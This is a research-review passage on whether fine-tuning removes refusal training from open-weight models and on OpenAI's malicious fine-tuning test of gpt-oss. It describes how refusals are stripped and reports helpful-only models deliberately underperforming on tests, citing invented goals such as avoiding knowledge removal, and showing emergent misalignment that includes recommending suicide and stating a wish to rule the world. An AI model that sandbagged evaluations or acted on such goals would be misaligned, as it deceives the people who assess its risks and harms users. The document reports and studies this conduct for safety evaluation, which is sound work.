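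Fine-tuning increased harmful compliance substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data for the same time fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed. The Llama models complied more often on average at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, but the Mistral models showed no clear difference.

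The nine-point range across random seeds is about as large as the gaps that remained between the two versions of Llama 2 after harmful training, so those gaps could be partly noise. But all four were in the same direction, and the gaps after ordinary training were mostly much larger.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a more basic problem, which is that an automatic judge can classify meaningless responses as unsafe. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, checked whether the models had learned the task, and gave them 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks. After training on a dataset of school science questions with one-letter answers, the Qwen models often answered the harmful prompts with a single letter too. The judge, Llama Guard, classified many of these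 responses as unsafe. The measured harmfulness of the larger Qwen model rose from 7% to 36%, but much of the increase probably reflected a lost ability to converse normally rather than a new willingness to help with harm.

The same mistake could mislead a developer checking whether domain fine-tuning has removed refusals. A model trained on multiple-choice questions about weapons might stop refusing only because it has stopped writing sentences. Its refusal rate would fall to zero, but it would score very poorly on an open-ended test, and this would look like a lack of knowledge.

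Conclusions also depended on the benchmark and the judge. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another. For the smallest Llama model trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard often recorded a fall in harmfulness while a second judge, which measured compliance instead of harm, recorded a rise. The two can disagree because a model can answer a harmful prompt without giving dangerous help. Compliance is the relevant measure for the question of convergence, but most of the studies above report harmfulness or a mixture of the two.

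### What decides the outcome

Whether domain fine-tuning undoes refusal training depends most on what the training data contains. Supervised fine-tuning on answers to requests the model would refuse directly teaches it to comply, and dozens of examples can be enough. Training on scientific papers or ordinary exam questions doesn't directly teach this, even if they contain the knowledge an attacker would want. A developer's domain dataset can fall anywhere between these. For example, a set of laboratory protocols might remove refusals about routine methods but not those about dangerous organisms.

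Two experiments suggest why even harmless data has some effect. Fraser and colleagues trained the small Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions instead of the datasets' answers. It lost much less of its safety, so new content seems to do more damage than updating the weights alone. Hsiung and colleagues found that safeguards were usually weaker when the original safety data resembled the later training data. After training on SAMSum, for example, the larger Llama 2 gave unsafe responses 80% of the time if its 5,000 safety examples were the most similar to the new task, and 70% if they were the least similar.

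Longer training does not reliably remove refusals. Qi and colleagues found that more passes through Alpaca did not necessarily increase harmfulness, whereas Fraser and colleagues saw it rise or stay level. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell, for reasons they could not explain. Both 8-billion-parameter models in their experiments usually ended about as harmful as they had started.

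The training method matters too. In reinforcement learning, the safety-trained checkpoint has to produce a correct answer before training can reward one. If it attempts a question with probability *c* and gets an attempted question right with probability *a*, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *ca*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose both checkpoints get eight tries at each question and are right 20% of the time when they attempt an answer. A helpful-only checkpoint that attempts an answer on 98% of tries will get at least one correct answer on about 83% of the questions. A safety-trained checkpoint that attempts an answer on 2% of tries will get one on only about 3%, so at first nearly all the questions give it nothing to learn from. Once it has been rewarded for a few answers, it may begin to comply more often, which would shrink its disadvantage. If it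 never attempts an answer, more tries do not help.

The importance of a slow start depends on the budget. Suppose a developer can afford *B* units of training and the safety-trained checkpoint uses *u* of them to unlearn its refusals. If the two checkpoints are otherwise equal,

*f*<sub>S</sub>(*B*) ≈ *f*<sub>H</sub>(*B* − *u*).

When *u* is 100 examples and *B* is 10,000, 1% of the training is lost and the final scores should be almost the same. When *B* is 300, a third is lost. Training on supervised answers to refused questions may reduce the loss, because each example teaches both the subject and compliance. The equation assumes that the refusals eventually disappear. If the domain data never teaches the model to comply with the requests in the test, no value of *u* is large enough, and a larger *B* produces a model that knows more but still refuses.

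A developer can check whether refusals persist by measuring how often the fine-tuned checkpoint complies on the capability test and reading some of the responses to confirm they are coherent attempts. If the compliance rate is low, the fine-tuned score is too low to support an upper-bound claim. A high rate rules out outright refusal as the reason for failure, but the model may still give deliberately vague answers or have spent too much of its training learning to comply.

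## What did OpenAI find when it fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might?

OpenAI found that fine-tuning raised gpt-oss-120b's biology scores, mostly because the model stopped refusing and got better at using a web browser. Fine-tuning barely changed its cybersecurity scores, because the model had never refused those tasks. On most tests the fine-tuned model scored below o3, an older OpenAI model that the company had already judged under its danger threshold. OpenAI released the weights in August 2025.

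Wallace and colleagues did this work before OpenAI released gpt-oss and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They call the method malicious fine-tuning. They report their biology results in stages, which shows how much of the improvement came from removing refusals and how much from teaching the model more biology.

The danger threshold is the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage without it. The framework also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune for self-improvement because they considered the model far from High there and doubted that a little more training would change that.

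### The assumed attacker

The attacker in the study has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on harmful subjects and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so they have to start from the released weights.

The line between adding to a model and building one is not entirely clear. According to the model card, OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. The estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, but it suggests that attackers who could build a model differ from those who could only add to one more in expertise than in money.

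The study did not cover better-resourced groups. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. Someone with bad intentions could then use that version without paying for the retraining.

### How OpenAI trained the model

Wallace and colleagues started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b that had already been through safety training and was about as capable as the released version. They trained it with the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, which few outsiders could match.

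OpenAI first gave gpt-oss anti-refusal training, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero without lowering its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

For biology, OpenAI combined the anti-refusal data with biology questions, exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and web browsing practice. The model learned to comply and learned biology in the same run, which did not start from a finished helpful-only checkpoint. When the run began, the model still refused most questions on the test that drew refusals.

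For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a system or analyses a program to recover hidden text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions.

### Biology scores before and after

OpenAI used four main biology tests:

- Gryphon Free Response asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.
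- Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of things that people usually learn only by working in the field.
- ProtocolQA describes a published laboratory procedure that contains a mistake and asks how to fix it.
- TroubleshootingBench does the same with procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that are not available online.

The table gives the scores, in per cent, that Wallace and colleagues plotted for gpt-oss at each stage and for the models they compared it with. The values are approximate. The three rival open-weight models were tested without browsing or fine-tuning.

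| Model | Gryphon | Tacit Knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browsing added | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, browsing and biology data added | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| Helpful-only o3 with browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
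| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 80 | 54 | 36.4 |

On Gryphon, gpt-oss's score rose from 0 to 71.5. Removing the refusals added 62.5 points, while browsing and the biology data added between four and five points each. A developer who tested only the safety-trained checkpoint would have recorded a score of 0, even though the model could score about three times as high as the human experts.

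The other three tests cover harmless laboratory work, and the model rarely refused their questions. Removing refusals had little effect on the scores, changing two of them by one point or less and lowering ProtocolQA by four points, or about four questions out of 108. On Tacit Knowledge, browsing added more than eight points and the biology data added almost nothing.

Early experiments had shown the model furthest behind human experts in protocol debugging, and OpenAI built training data specifically to improve that skill. But from the first stage to the last, the ProtocolQA score rose by the equivalent of less than two questions. It stayed well below both the 42% that OpenAI gives for the median expert and the 54% in the table.

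Differences this small could easily be noise. Wallace and colleagues drew 95% confidence intervals on their charts but did not give the exact values, and they describe some of the intervals as several percentage points wide. TroubleshootingBench has 52 questions, so the improvement there, from 23.0% to 25.7%, also amounts to fewer than two questions. The jump on Gryphon is far too large to be due to chance.

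SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, which showed the same pattern. On a test of knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Wallace and colleagues reported scores of about 49% once the refusals were gone, 54% with browsing and 54% again after the biology training. On a test of very rare expert knowledge, the scores were 42%, 50% and 48%, in the same order. On a molecular biology test, they stayed between 48% and 49%.

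The biology data may have added so little because the model was close to its limit, having been through extensive reinforcement learning before anyone tried to make it dangerous. Or the data may have been too limited to teach it much. Wallace and colleagues mention both possibilities and describe their data as relatively small-scale and incomplete. The first explanation supports the upper-bound claim, but if the second is right, an attacker with better data could go further.

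### Cybersecurity scores before and after

Two cybersecurity tests could show whether fine-tuning had helped. One was a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The easier high-school and college challenges couldn't show this because the model had trained on them. The other was a set of five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model has to plan and carry out an entire attack.

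Fine-tuning slightly improved the score on the professional challenges, but the new score was within the confidence interval of the old one. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. The confidence intervals are labelled 95% but cover only 90%, because they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. They also reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same challenges.

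No model solved any of the cyber ranges without help. OpenAI's model card reports that the models still solved nothing when given hints, but OpenAI's study implies that they had some success.

Neither of the two main sources of improvement in biology helped much in the cyber tests. gpt-oss never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing was available, but the fine-tuned model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found something that helped in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge and happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools or gave up on approaches that were working.

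Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful solutions from a stronger model and letting gpt-oss choose between several possible next steps. None of the alternatives added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far this would go, they fitted a curve for the percentage of professional challenges that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts:

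*solved(k) = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)<sup>k<sup>α</sup></sup>)*.

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for a model's tendency to fail in the same way each time. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, then 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reaches 75% after 367 attempts. Someone searching published code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed first.

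The model already attempted every cyber task, so starting from a safety-trained or a helpful-only checkpoint should give similar results on these tests. That may not be true of all cybersecurity work. Competition puzzles look harmless, but the model might well refuse a request to attack a named company.

### o3 as the measure of danger

OpenAI's argument depends heavily on the comparison with o3. If o3 is below High and fine-tuned gpt-oss is no better than o3, then gpt-oss should be below High too.

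OpenAI compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 chosen to suit each subject. In biology it used a helpful-only o3, to approximate what people could get from the public model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. In cybersecurity it used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time. Both choices are reasonable. If OpenAI had used a version of o3 that refused the Gryphon questions, the refusals alone would have made gpt-oss look far more dangerous than o3.

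It is less clear how much reassurance "below High" should give, because o3 was already very capable in biology and fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with it on SecureBio's tests. METR point out that, by OpenAI's own measurements, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety also tested o3 on practical virology problems. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

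The models were also level on two of OpenAI's own tests. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge, although in their plot gpt-oss is about one point behind. The clearest differences are on the two protocol-debugging tests, where o3 led by 11 and 6.5 points. Much of the case for calling gpt-oss less dangerous than o3 therefore rests on its weaker protocol debugging.

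One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test measured the same thing and that removing it would leave a major gap. Dropping the test would also have removed the only result where o3 had fallen short of the experts.

### Comparison with other open-weight models

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers anything they could not already download. It concluded that the release might add a little in biology but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. The table supports this conclusion for Gryphon and Tacit Knowledge, where at least one rival did about as well as fine-tuned gpt-oss. The evidence is weaker for TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was significantly better than all three rivals even before fine-tuning.

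OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rivals, so the comparison was uneven. For Gryphon, it got past the rivals' refusals with specially written prompts and repeated attempts. Fine-tuned rivals would probably have scored higher, making the capability added by gpt-oss look even smaller. Because this bias works against OpenAI's conclusion, it makes the conclusion stronger.

A more serious problem is that the standard of comparison changes as new models are released. SecureBio compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open-weight model available for the purpose, and found gpt-oss generally better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI added them to its comparison and concluded that gpt-oss, though no less capable than before, would not significantly advance the state of the art because its competitors had caught up.

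If every developer reasons this way, a series of releases that each go slightly beyond the last can add up to something dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's approach in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* for relying on a shifting baseline and internal rules, with no external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals have also appeared online, so people have actually done what OpenAI simulated in the first stage of its study.

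The comparison dates from one month in 2025, and by late 2026 it is out of date. Kimi K2.5, a successor to one of the three rivals, scored more than twice the human experts' average on the DNA-design task in ABC-Bench. Closed models have improved too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the virology test where o3 had scored 43.8%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A developer repeating OpenAI's study today would need newer rivals and could not assume that a model level with the best closed model is below the High threshold.

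### Did filtering the biology data make a difference?

OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. If this had left gpt-oss short of biological knowledge, an attacker might be able to restore it with more pre-training, and the fine-tuned scores would underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

To check whether filtering gpt-oss's biology data had made it weaker in biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The two performed about equally on general benchmarks, but OpenAI had not reduced o4-mini's biology data in the same way. The researchers gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training and expected it to do better than gpt-oss in biology, but it did not. gpt-oss's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. They concluded that the filtering had achieved little,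 and that an attacker might not quickly gain much by adding the biology data back.

This evidence is indirect because the two models differ in more than their biology data, and any of the other differences could have hidden an effect. The comparison also mainly tests the effect of halving ordinary biology data. A small amount of missing hazardous material could matter for a few dangerous tasks without changing the average score on general biology questions. A direct test would be to continue pre-training gpt-oss on the removed documents. Wallace and colleagues did not try this, but they list it among the things that might have raised its scores further.

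### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

The review improved the study. METR asked for training data that was more like ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added the exercises in finding protocol errors. METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability, so OpenAI published results for the model with only its refusals removed. Outsiders need those results to tell where the Gryphon gain came from. OpenAI also corrected an early version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and ran all the models again.

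But METR's review was narrow. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it, and it could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review before publication.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for classifying a model as High. It asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain its reasoning. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss had not reached High, so outsiders can examine the scores but can't check how OpenAI used them to reach that decision.

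Later evidence has also weakened OpenAI's reason for rejecting one urgent recommendation. The recommendation was to measure what an attacker could do with a closed model and an open one together, using the open model wherever the closed one refused. OpenAI replied that this would show little because closed models rarely refused any of its tests except Gryphon. SecureBio later reported that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of the tests it had used for gpt-oss. When closed models refuse that often, an open model that answers those questions could be more useful to an attacker than its own scores suggest.

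### What OpenAI did not test

The study did not compare starting checkpoints. OpenAI did not repeat the biology training from the base checkpoint, from a finished helpful-only checkpoint, or from the safety-trained checkpoint without the anti-refusal data. That last run would have shown whether biology training removes refusals by itself. Its Gryphon score would probably have been between 0 and about 70, depending on how many refusals remained. There were few refusals on the other three biology tests or in cybersecurity, so leaving out the anti-refusal data would probably have made little difference there.

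OpenAI did not try every way of raising the scores. Wallace and colleagues point out that their cyber training data contained no previously unknown weaknesses in real software, and that they gave the model fairly simple tools. More elaborate systems, which divide a task between several copies of a model, have done better in other research. OpenAI did try having the model answer the same biology question many times and taking the most common answer, but this did not improve the scores.

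The model card is inconsistent about whether its results are upper or lower bounds. OpenAI describes the biology tests as measuring the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but warns that the cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds, because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially. The same warning applies to the biology results, so both sets are good evidence about an attacker who uses roughly OpenAI's methods and data, but much weaker evidence about one who finds a better approach.

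## How faithfully does a helpful-only model represent one stripped by an attacker?

A helpful-only model represents a stripped one fairly well if the developer made it by training refusals out of the safety-trained checkpoint, since an attacker who has only the released weights must start there too. It may be more capable than a model stripped by a careless attacker, because removing refusals clumsily damages a model's other abilities. It may also score lower than a stripped model would, because some helpful-only models still refuse or deliberately underperform.

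### Leaving refusals out or training them away

OpenAI has used both methods. It trained the refusals out of gpt-oss. To make a helpful-only GPT-4o, it instead filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data, then rewarded the model for answering every request (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*).

Leaving refusals out of training does not always stop a model from refusing, which may be why OpenAI added the reward step for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues also used a version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, that OpenAI had trained without safety data. It still refused in some subjects, though in those subjects it was often easier to trick than the original o3-mini. A model can also learn to refuse before post-training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) found that some base models often refused harmful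 requests after being trained to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics.

An attacker who downloads the released weights gets a model that has already been through refusal training. Repeating post-training without it would require the developer's base checkpoint, data and methods, so the attacker has to train the refusals away or edit the weights to suppress them. A developer can therefore match the attacker's model more closely by removing refusals from the released checkpoint than by training a helpful-only model that never had them.

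A helpful-only model made by leaving out safety data comes from a branch of training that outsiders can't access. It avoids any loss of ability that refusal training causes, so it may score higher than any copy stripped by an attacker. The evidence for such a loss is weak, though. The Llama 2 models that Hsiung and colleagues trained with safety data learned to summarise at least as well as those trained without it. Leaving out safety-related requests could also lower the score, because the remaining post-training data probably contains fewer expert answers about dangerous subjects.

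### What clumsy removal costs

In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) show that outsiders can remove the refusals from open-weight models with what they call a relatively simple recipe. They did this to ten models, named the altered copies Jinx, and compared them with the originals on 100 harmful requests, the 448 science questions in GPQA and 64 mathematics problems. The table gives the results for three of the models, in per cent.

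| Model | Refusals before and after | GPQA before and after | Mathematics before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89 → 0 | 66.9 → 62.6 | 87.1 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86 → 0 | 60.3 → 59.1 | 81.6 → 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 → 0 | 57.6 → 51.5 | 75.0 → 63.3 |

Zhao and Dong call the loss of ability minor. That is fair for the 14-billion-parameter model, but the smallest of the three lost almost 12 points in mathematics. The mathematics test is short, so the largest model's seven-point fall amounts to between four and five problems. Its fall on GPQA, equivalent to about 19 questions, is harder to dismiss.

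Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss without any such loss on GPQA, and they needed only mild adjustments to the training settings. The team that did see a loss worked on a different model, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from OpenAI's skill. Still, it suggests that a developer's helpful-only model may keep abilities that a cruder removal of refusals would damage.

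How much this matters for dangerous subjects is less certain. The Llama copies that Dombrowski and colleagues trained further got worse at harmless trivia but not at WMDP. However, WMDP's multiple-choice questions may miss damage that would show up in a long laboratory plan.

Whether to lower a helpful-only score also depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. An upper-bound claim covers every realistic user, including the most skilled. Once one competent person has published a cleanly stripped copy of an open-weight model, everyone else can download it. Zhao and Dong released their stripped model and said they were working on more efficient methods. The possibility that an attacker is careless is therefore a poor reason to lower the score for an open-weight model. It is a better reason if the weights are stolen, because a small group may have to strip the model itself.

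### Helpful-only models that still hold back

The 2026 study tested five existing helpful-only models. Three were Anthropic's own versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, to which the researchers had access. The other two were the 32-billion-parameter Jinx and a copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its weights edited to remove refusals. The researchers worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme and in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

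Most of the five models complied with nearly all the requests in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused requests on StrongREJECT and several other tests, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. So a model that its developer labels "helpful-only" can still refuse many of a tester's requests.

Each of these refusals lowers the score on an automatic test, but an attacker can simply ask again. If a model refuses a request with probability *r* on each independent attempt, the chance that it refuses all *k* attempts is *r<sup>k</sup>*. With a 20% refusal rate, a model can lose up to 20% of the items on a one-attempt test, but after three attempts only 0.8% of the requests remain unanswered. Repetition does not help if the model always refuses the same subject. A patient attacker would then rephrase the request or train the model some more, which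 an automatic test would not do.

Some models still give slanted answers after they stop refusing. Qwen models refuse or slant their answers on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, and the researchers counted both as censorship. One of the researchers later published figures that make it possible to separate refusals from slanted answers. The figures are percentages of questions, for models that reasoned before answering.

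| Model | Refused | Answered with the party's slant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, original | 21.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, edited weights | 0.0 | 96.5 |
| Jinx 32B | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Editing the weights removed every refusal from Qwen3.5, but the share of questions that got a direct answer fell from 6.5% to 3.5%. Someone measuring only refusals would have considered the removal a complete success. Jinx refused none of Zhao and Dong's harmful requests but refused one in twenty of these questions. The figures for the Claude models have wide margins of error.

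These percentages show that a model can learn two ways of withholding information on a subject, and that removing one can leave the other in place. If a developer trained its model both to refuse questions about dangerous experiments and to answer them vaguely, removing the refusals could leave the vague answers. The percentages concern political censorship, though, so they aren't estimates of how much a stripped model conceals about pathogens.

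Sandbagging is harder to spot than either. The researchers repeated a 2024 test in which a model does simple arithmetic. The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for a session, gives the model a goal. The model then reads a document suggesting that a high score would get in the way of that goal. Most of the helpful-only models underperformed about as often as their ordinary counterparts, or less often, but helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the ordinary version.

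The two versions' written reasoning suggests why. Ordinary Opus 4.5 often identified the situation as a test and rejected its premise. The helpful-only version reasoned that the assigned goal came before accuracy and got sums wrong on purpose. A model trained to follow every instruction may also follow one that implies it should fail.

This makes the result less alarming for ordinary capability tests, which do not give the model a goal that scoring well would undermine. But an evaluator who writes an elaborate scenario could introduce such a goal by accident, for example by mentioning that the company will retrain the model if the result is dangerous. An attacker has no reason to include such a detail, so if it leads the model to sandbag, the developer's estimate would be too low.

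### Misaligned, but perhaps no less capable

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of harmful data. In the best-known case, GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after being trained to write insecure code. Anti-refusal training also uses harmful data, so it could plausibly have a similar effect.

OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o was mildly misaligned. Wang and colleagues gave the model 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour and classed 7% of its responses as misaligned. In about half of these, a user had asked a harmless question about a personal problem and the model recommended suicide. Most of the rest were unrequested insults and reckless instructions for dangerous activities. OpenAI had trained the model to provide such material on request, and it also began producing it unprompted. Outside these areas,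 the model behaved normally.

The 2026 study found a wider range of results. Jinx was often flagrantly misaligned on eight open questions. Its answers included advice to do dangerous or criminal things, a stated desire to rule the world and sometimes invented instructions to ignore human laws. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 was misaligned much less often, and its misaligned answers were mostly requests for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The edited Qwen model was also somewhat misaligned.

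To test whether anti-refusal training caused the misalignment, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They mixed in mathematics problems to preserve general ability. Misalignment generally increased as training went on. They also trained a control group by repeating the imitation stage with the same amount of harmless data in place of the harmful examples. These models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no flagrant misalignment, so the misalignment came from the content of the data, not from fine-tuning as such.

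The researchers also trained one Qwen model on answers that three different models gave to identical prompts, and the amount of misalignment depended on which model had written them. They regard these experiments as cursory, but the result gives a reason to expect a developer's helpful-only model and an attacker's stripped copy to behave differently even when both comply with every request.

The models had several other defects. Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given. Most of the models agreed with users who described delusions. They also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that anti-refusal training stops a model from refusing by habit but doesn't make it simply follow its instructions.

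Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 is more reassuring. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals invented facts more often, argued slightly more for its own interests and cooperated much more with prompts that described it as having copied its weights out of the company. Anthropic still saw little sign of severe or covert problems that should significantly increase the risk of sandbagging. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 lightly fine-tuned to refuse less in classified government work. That model cooperated with misuse in more areas than Anthropic had intended, but measures of deception and sabotage barely changed.

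None of these tests measures skill in biology or cybersecurity, and it is easy to read too much into them. A model that recommends crimes to bored users may still design experiments as well as it did before. If a model expresses regret after answering, the grader can still score the answer, and ignoring an instruction to refuse does no harm in a capability test.

Some of the defects could still lower scores on particular tasks. Invented facts would hurt on questions that need exact knowledge. A model that expresses regret might stop partway through a long task with tools after reviewing its earlier steps. A model that has learned to accept what users tell it might be worse at finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. gpt-oss did slightly worse on ProtocolQA, which tests that skill, after OpenAI removed its refusals, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

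### Training the model to be helpful-only on purpose

The 2026 study hypothesizes that plain anti-refusal training is too shallow because it teaches a model to comply with particular requests but gives it no consistent account of what it is. The study therefore introduced a constitution, a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave, and tested two ways of training models on it.

One method added conversations about the constitution to the anti-refusal and mathematics data. During reinforcement learning, a second model judged whether responses followed the constitution. The other method also trained the model on synthetic documents, which a language model had written from the constitution. Both methods produced models that complied with harmful requests as reliably as before. These models were less misaligned, expressed less regret and were more willing to refuse when the system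 prompt told them to than models given only anti-refusal training. The Qwen versions also censored less. Agreement with delusions remained a problem despite training against it.

The researchers considered that they might have only hidden the misalignment until something triggered it. To test this, they gave the models harmful requests before asking questions about seeking power. The models trained on synthetic documents became slightly more misaligned, but much less so than other helpful-only models. The researchers also searched informally for other triggers and found none that worked consistently.

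For capability testing, though, the synthetic documents made things worse. Models trained on them underperformed on the arithmetic test significantly more often than ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones, even when the system prompt gave them no goal. In some of those cases, the written reasoning mentioned a goal nobody had assigned, such as getting deployed or avoiding having knowledge removed. The documents had given the models a more consistent character and, apparently, some tendency to preserve it.

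The choice between these methods therefore depends on what the helpful-only model is for. If it will help train other AI systems, low misalignment matters a great deal. If it will only be used to measure capabilities on a biology test, a misaligned model that always tries its best is more useful than a well-behaved one that sometimes deliberately underperforms. Constitutional training without synthetic documents looks like the better compromise, since it brought many of the same improvements without the extra sandbagging.

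### Which way each defect pushes the estimate

The table compares the developer's score with the score an attacker could get from the released weights. Only some of the defects have been shown to affect the accuracy of a model's answers.

| Defect or difference | Effect on the developer's estimate | Evidence of an effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Residual refusals | Too low | Direct, because a refused item scores zero |
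| Sandbagging | Too low | Shown for simple arithmetic, when the model has read that a high score has bad consequences |
| Slanted answers without refusal | Too low | Shown only for political questions |
| Cleaner removal by the developer | Too high for a careless attacker | Shown for general science and mathematics |
| More invented facts | Probably too low | Behaviour only |
| Emergent misalignment, regret, agreement with delusions | Unclear, perhaps none | Behaviour only |

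Refusals left in the developer's helpful-only version and accuracy lost in the attacker's copy can offset each other. Suppose, with invented scores, that a model would get 60 out of 100 with no refusals and no damage. The developer's version is undamaged but still refuses 10% of the items, so it scores 54. The attacker's copy never refuses but has lost 6% of its accuracy, about the proportion that the largest of the three Qwen models lost on GPQA, so it scores about 56. The developer's estimate is about two points too low. If the developer then removes the remaining refusals, its version scores 60, and the estimate is about four points too high.

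The second estimate less accurately predicts what this attacker would achieve, but it is a better basis for an upper-bound claim. A developer making such a claim should therefore worry more about remaining refusals and sandbagging than about removing refusals too thoroughly.

All of this describes the models before domain fine-tuning, which could change the results. Training on answers from the dangerous subject may remove the last refusals in that subject. Training on good worked solutions can also recover hidden ability, as Greenblatt and colleagues showed with their password-locked models. The same training might repair some of the damage in an attacker's copy, so its score could move closer to the helpful-only model's.

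Misalignment may not fade in the same way. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o on harmless data written by people, its misalignment rose to as much as three times the original level, in the same narrow areas as before. Fine-tuning on correct answers written by a model left misalignment about the same or reduced it. A developer that fine-tunes a helpful-only checkpoint on ordinary scientific writing could therefore make it behave worse, though not necessarily make it less capable.

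### Is it still better than a model that refuses?

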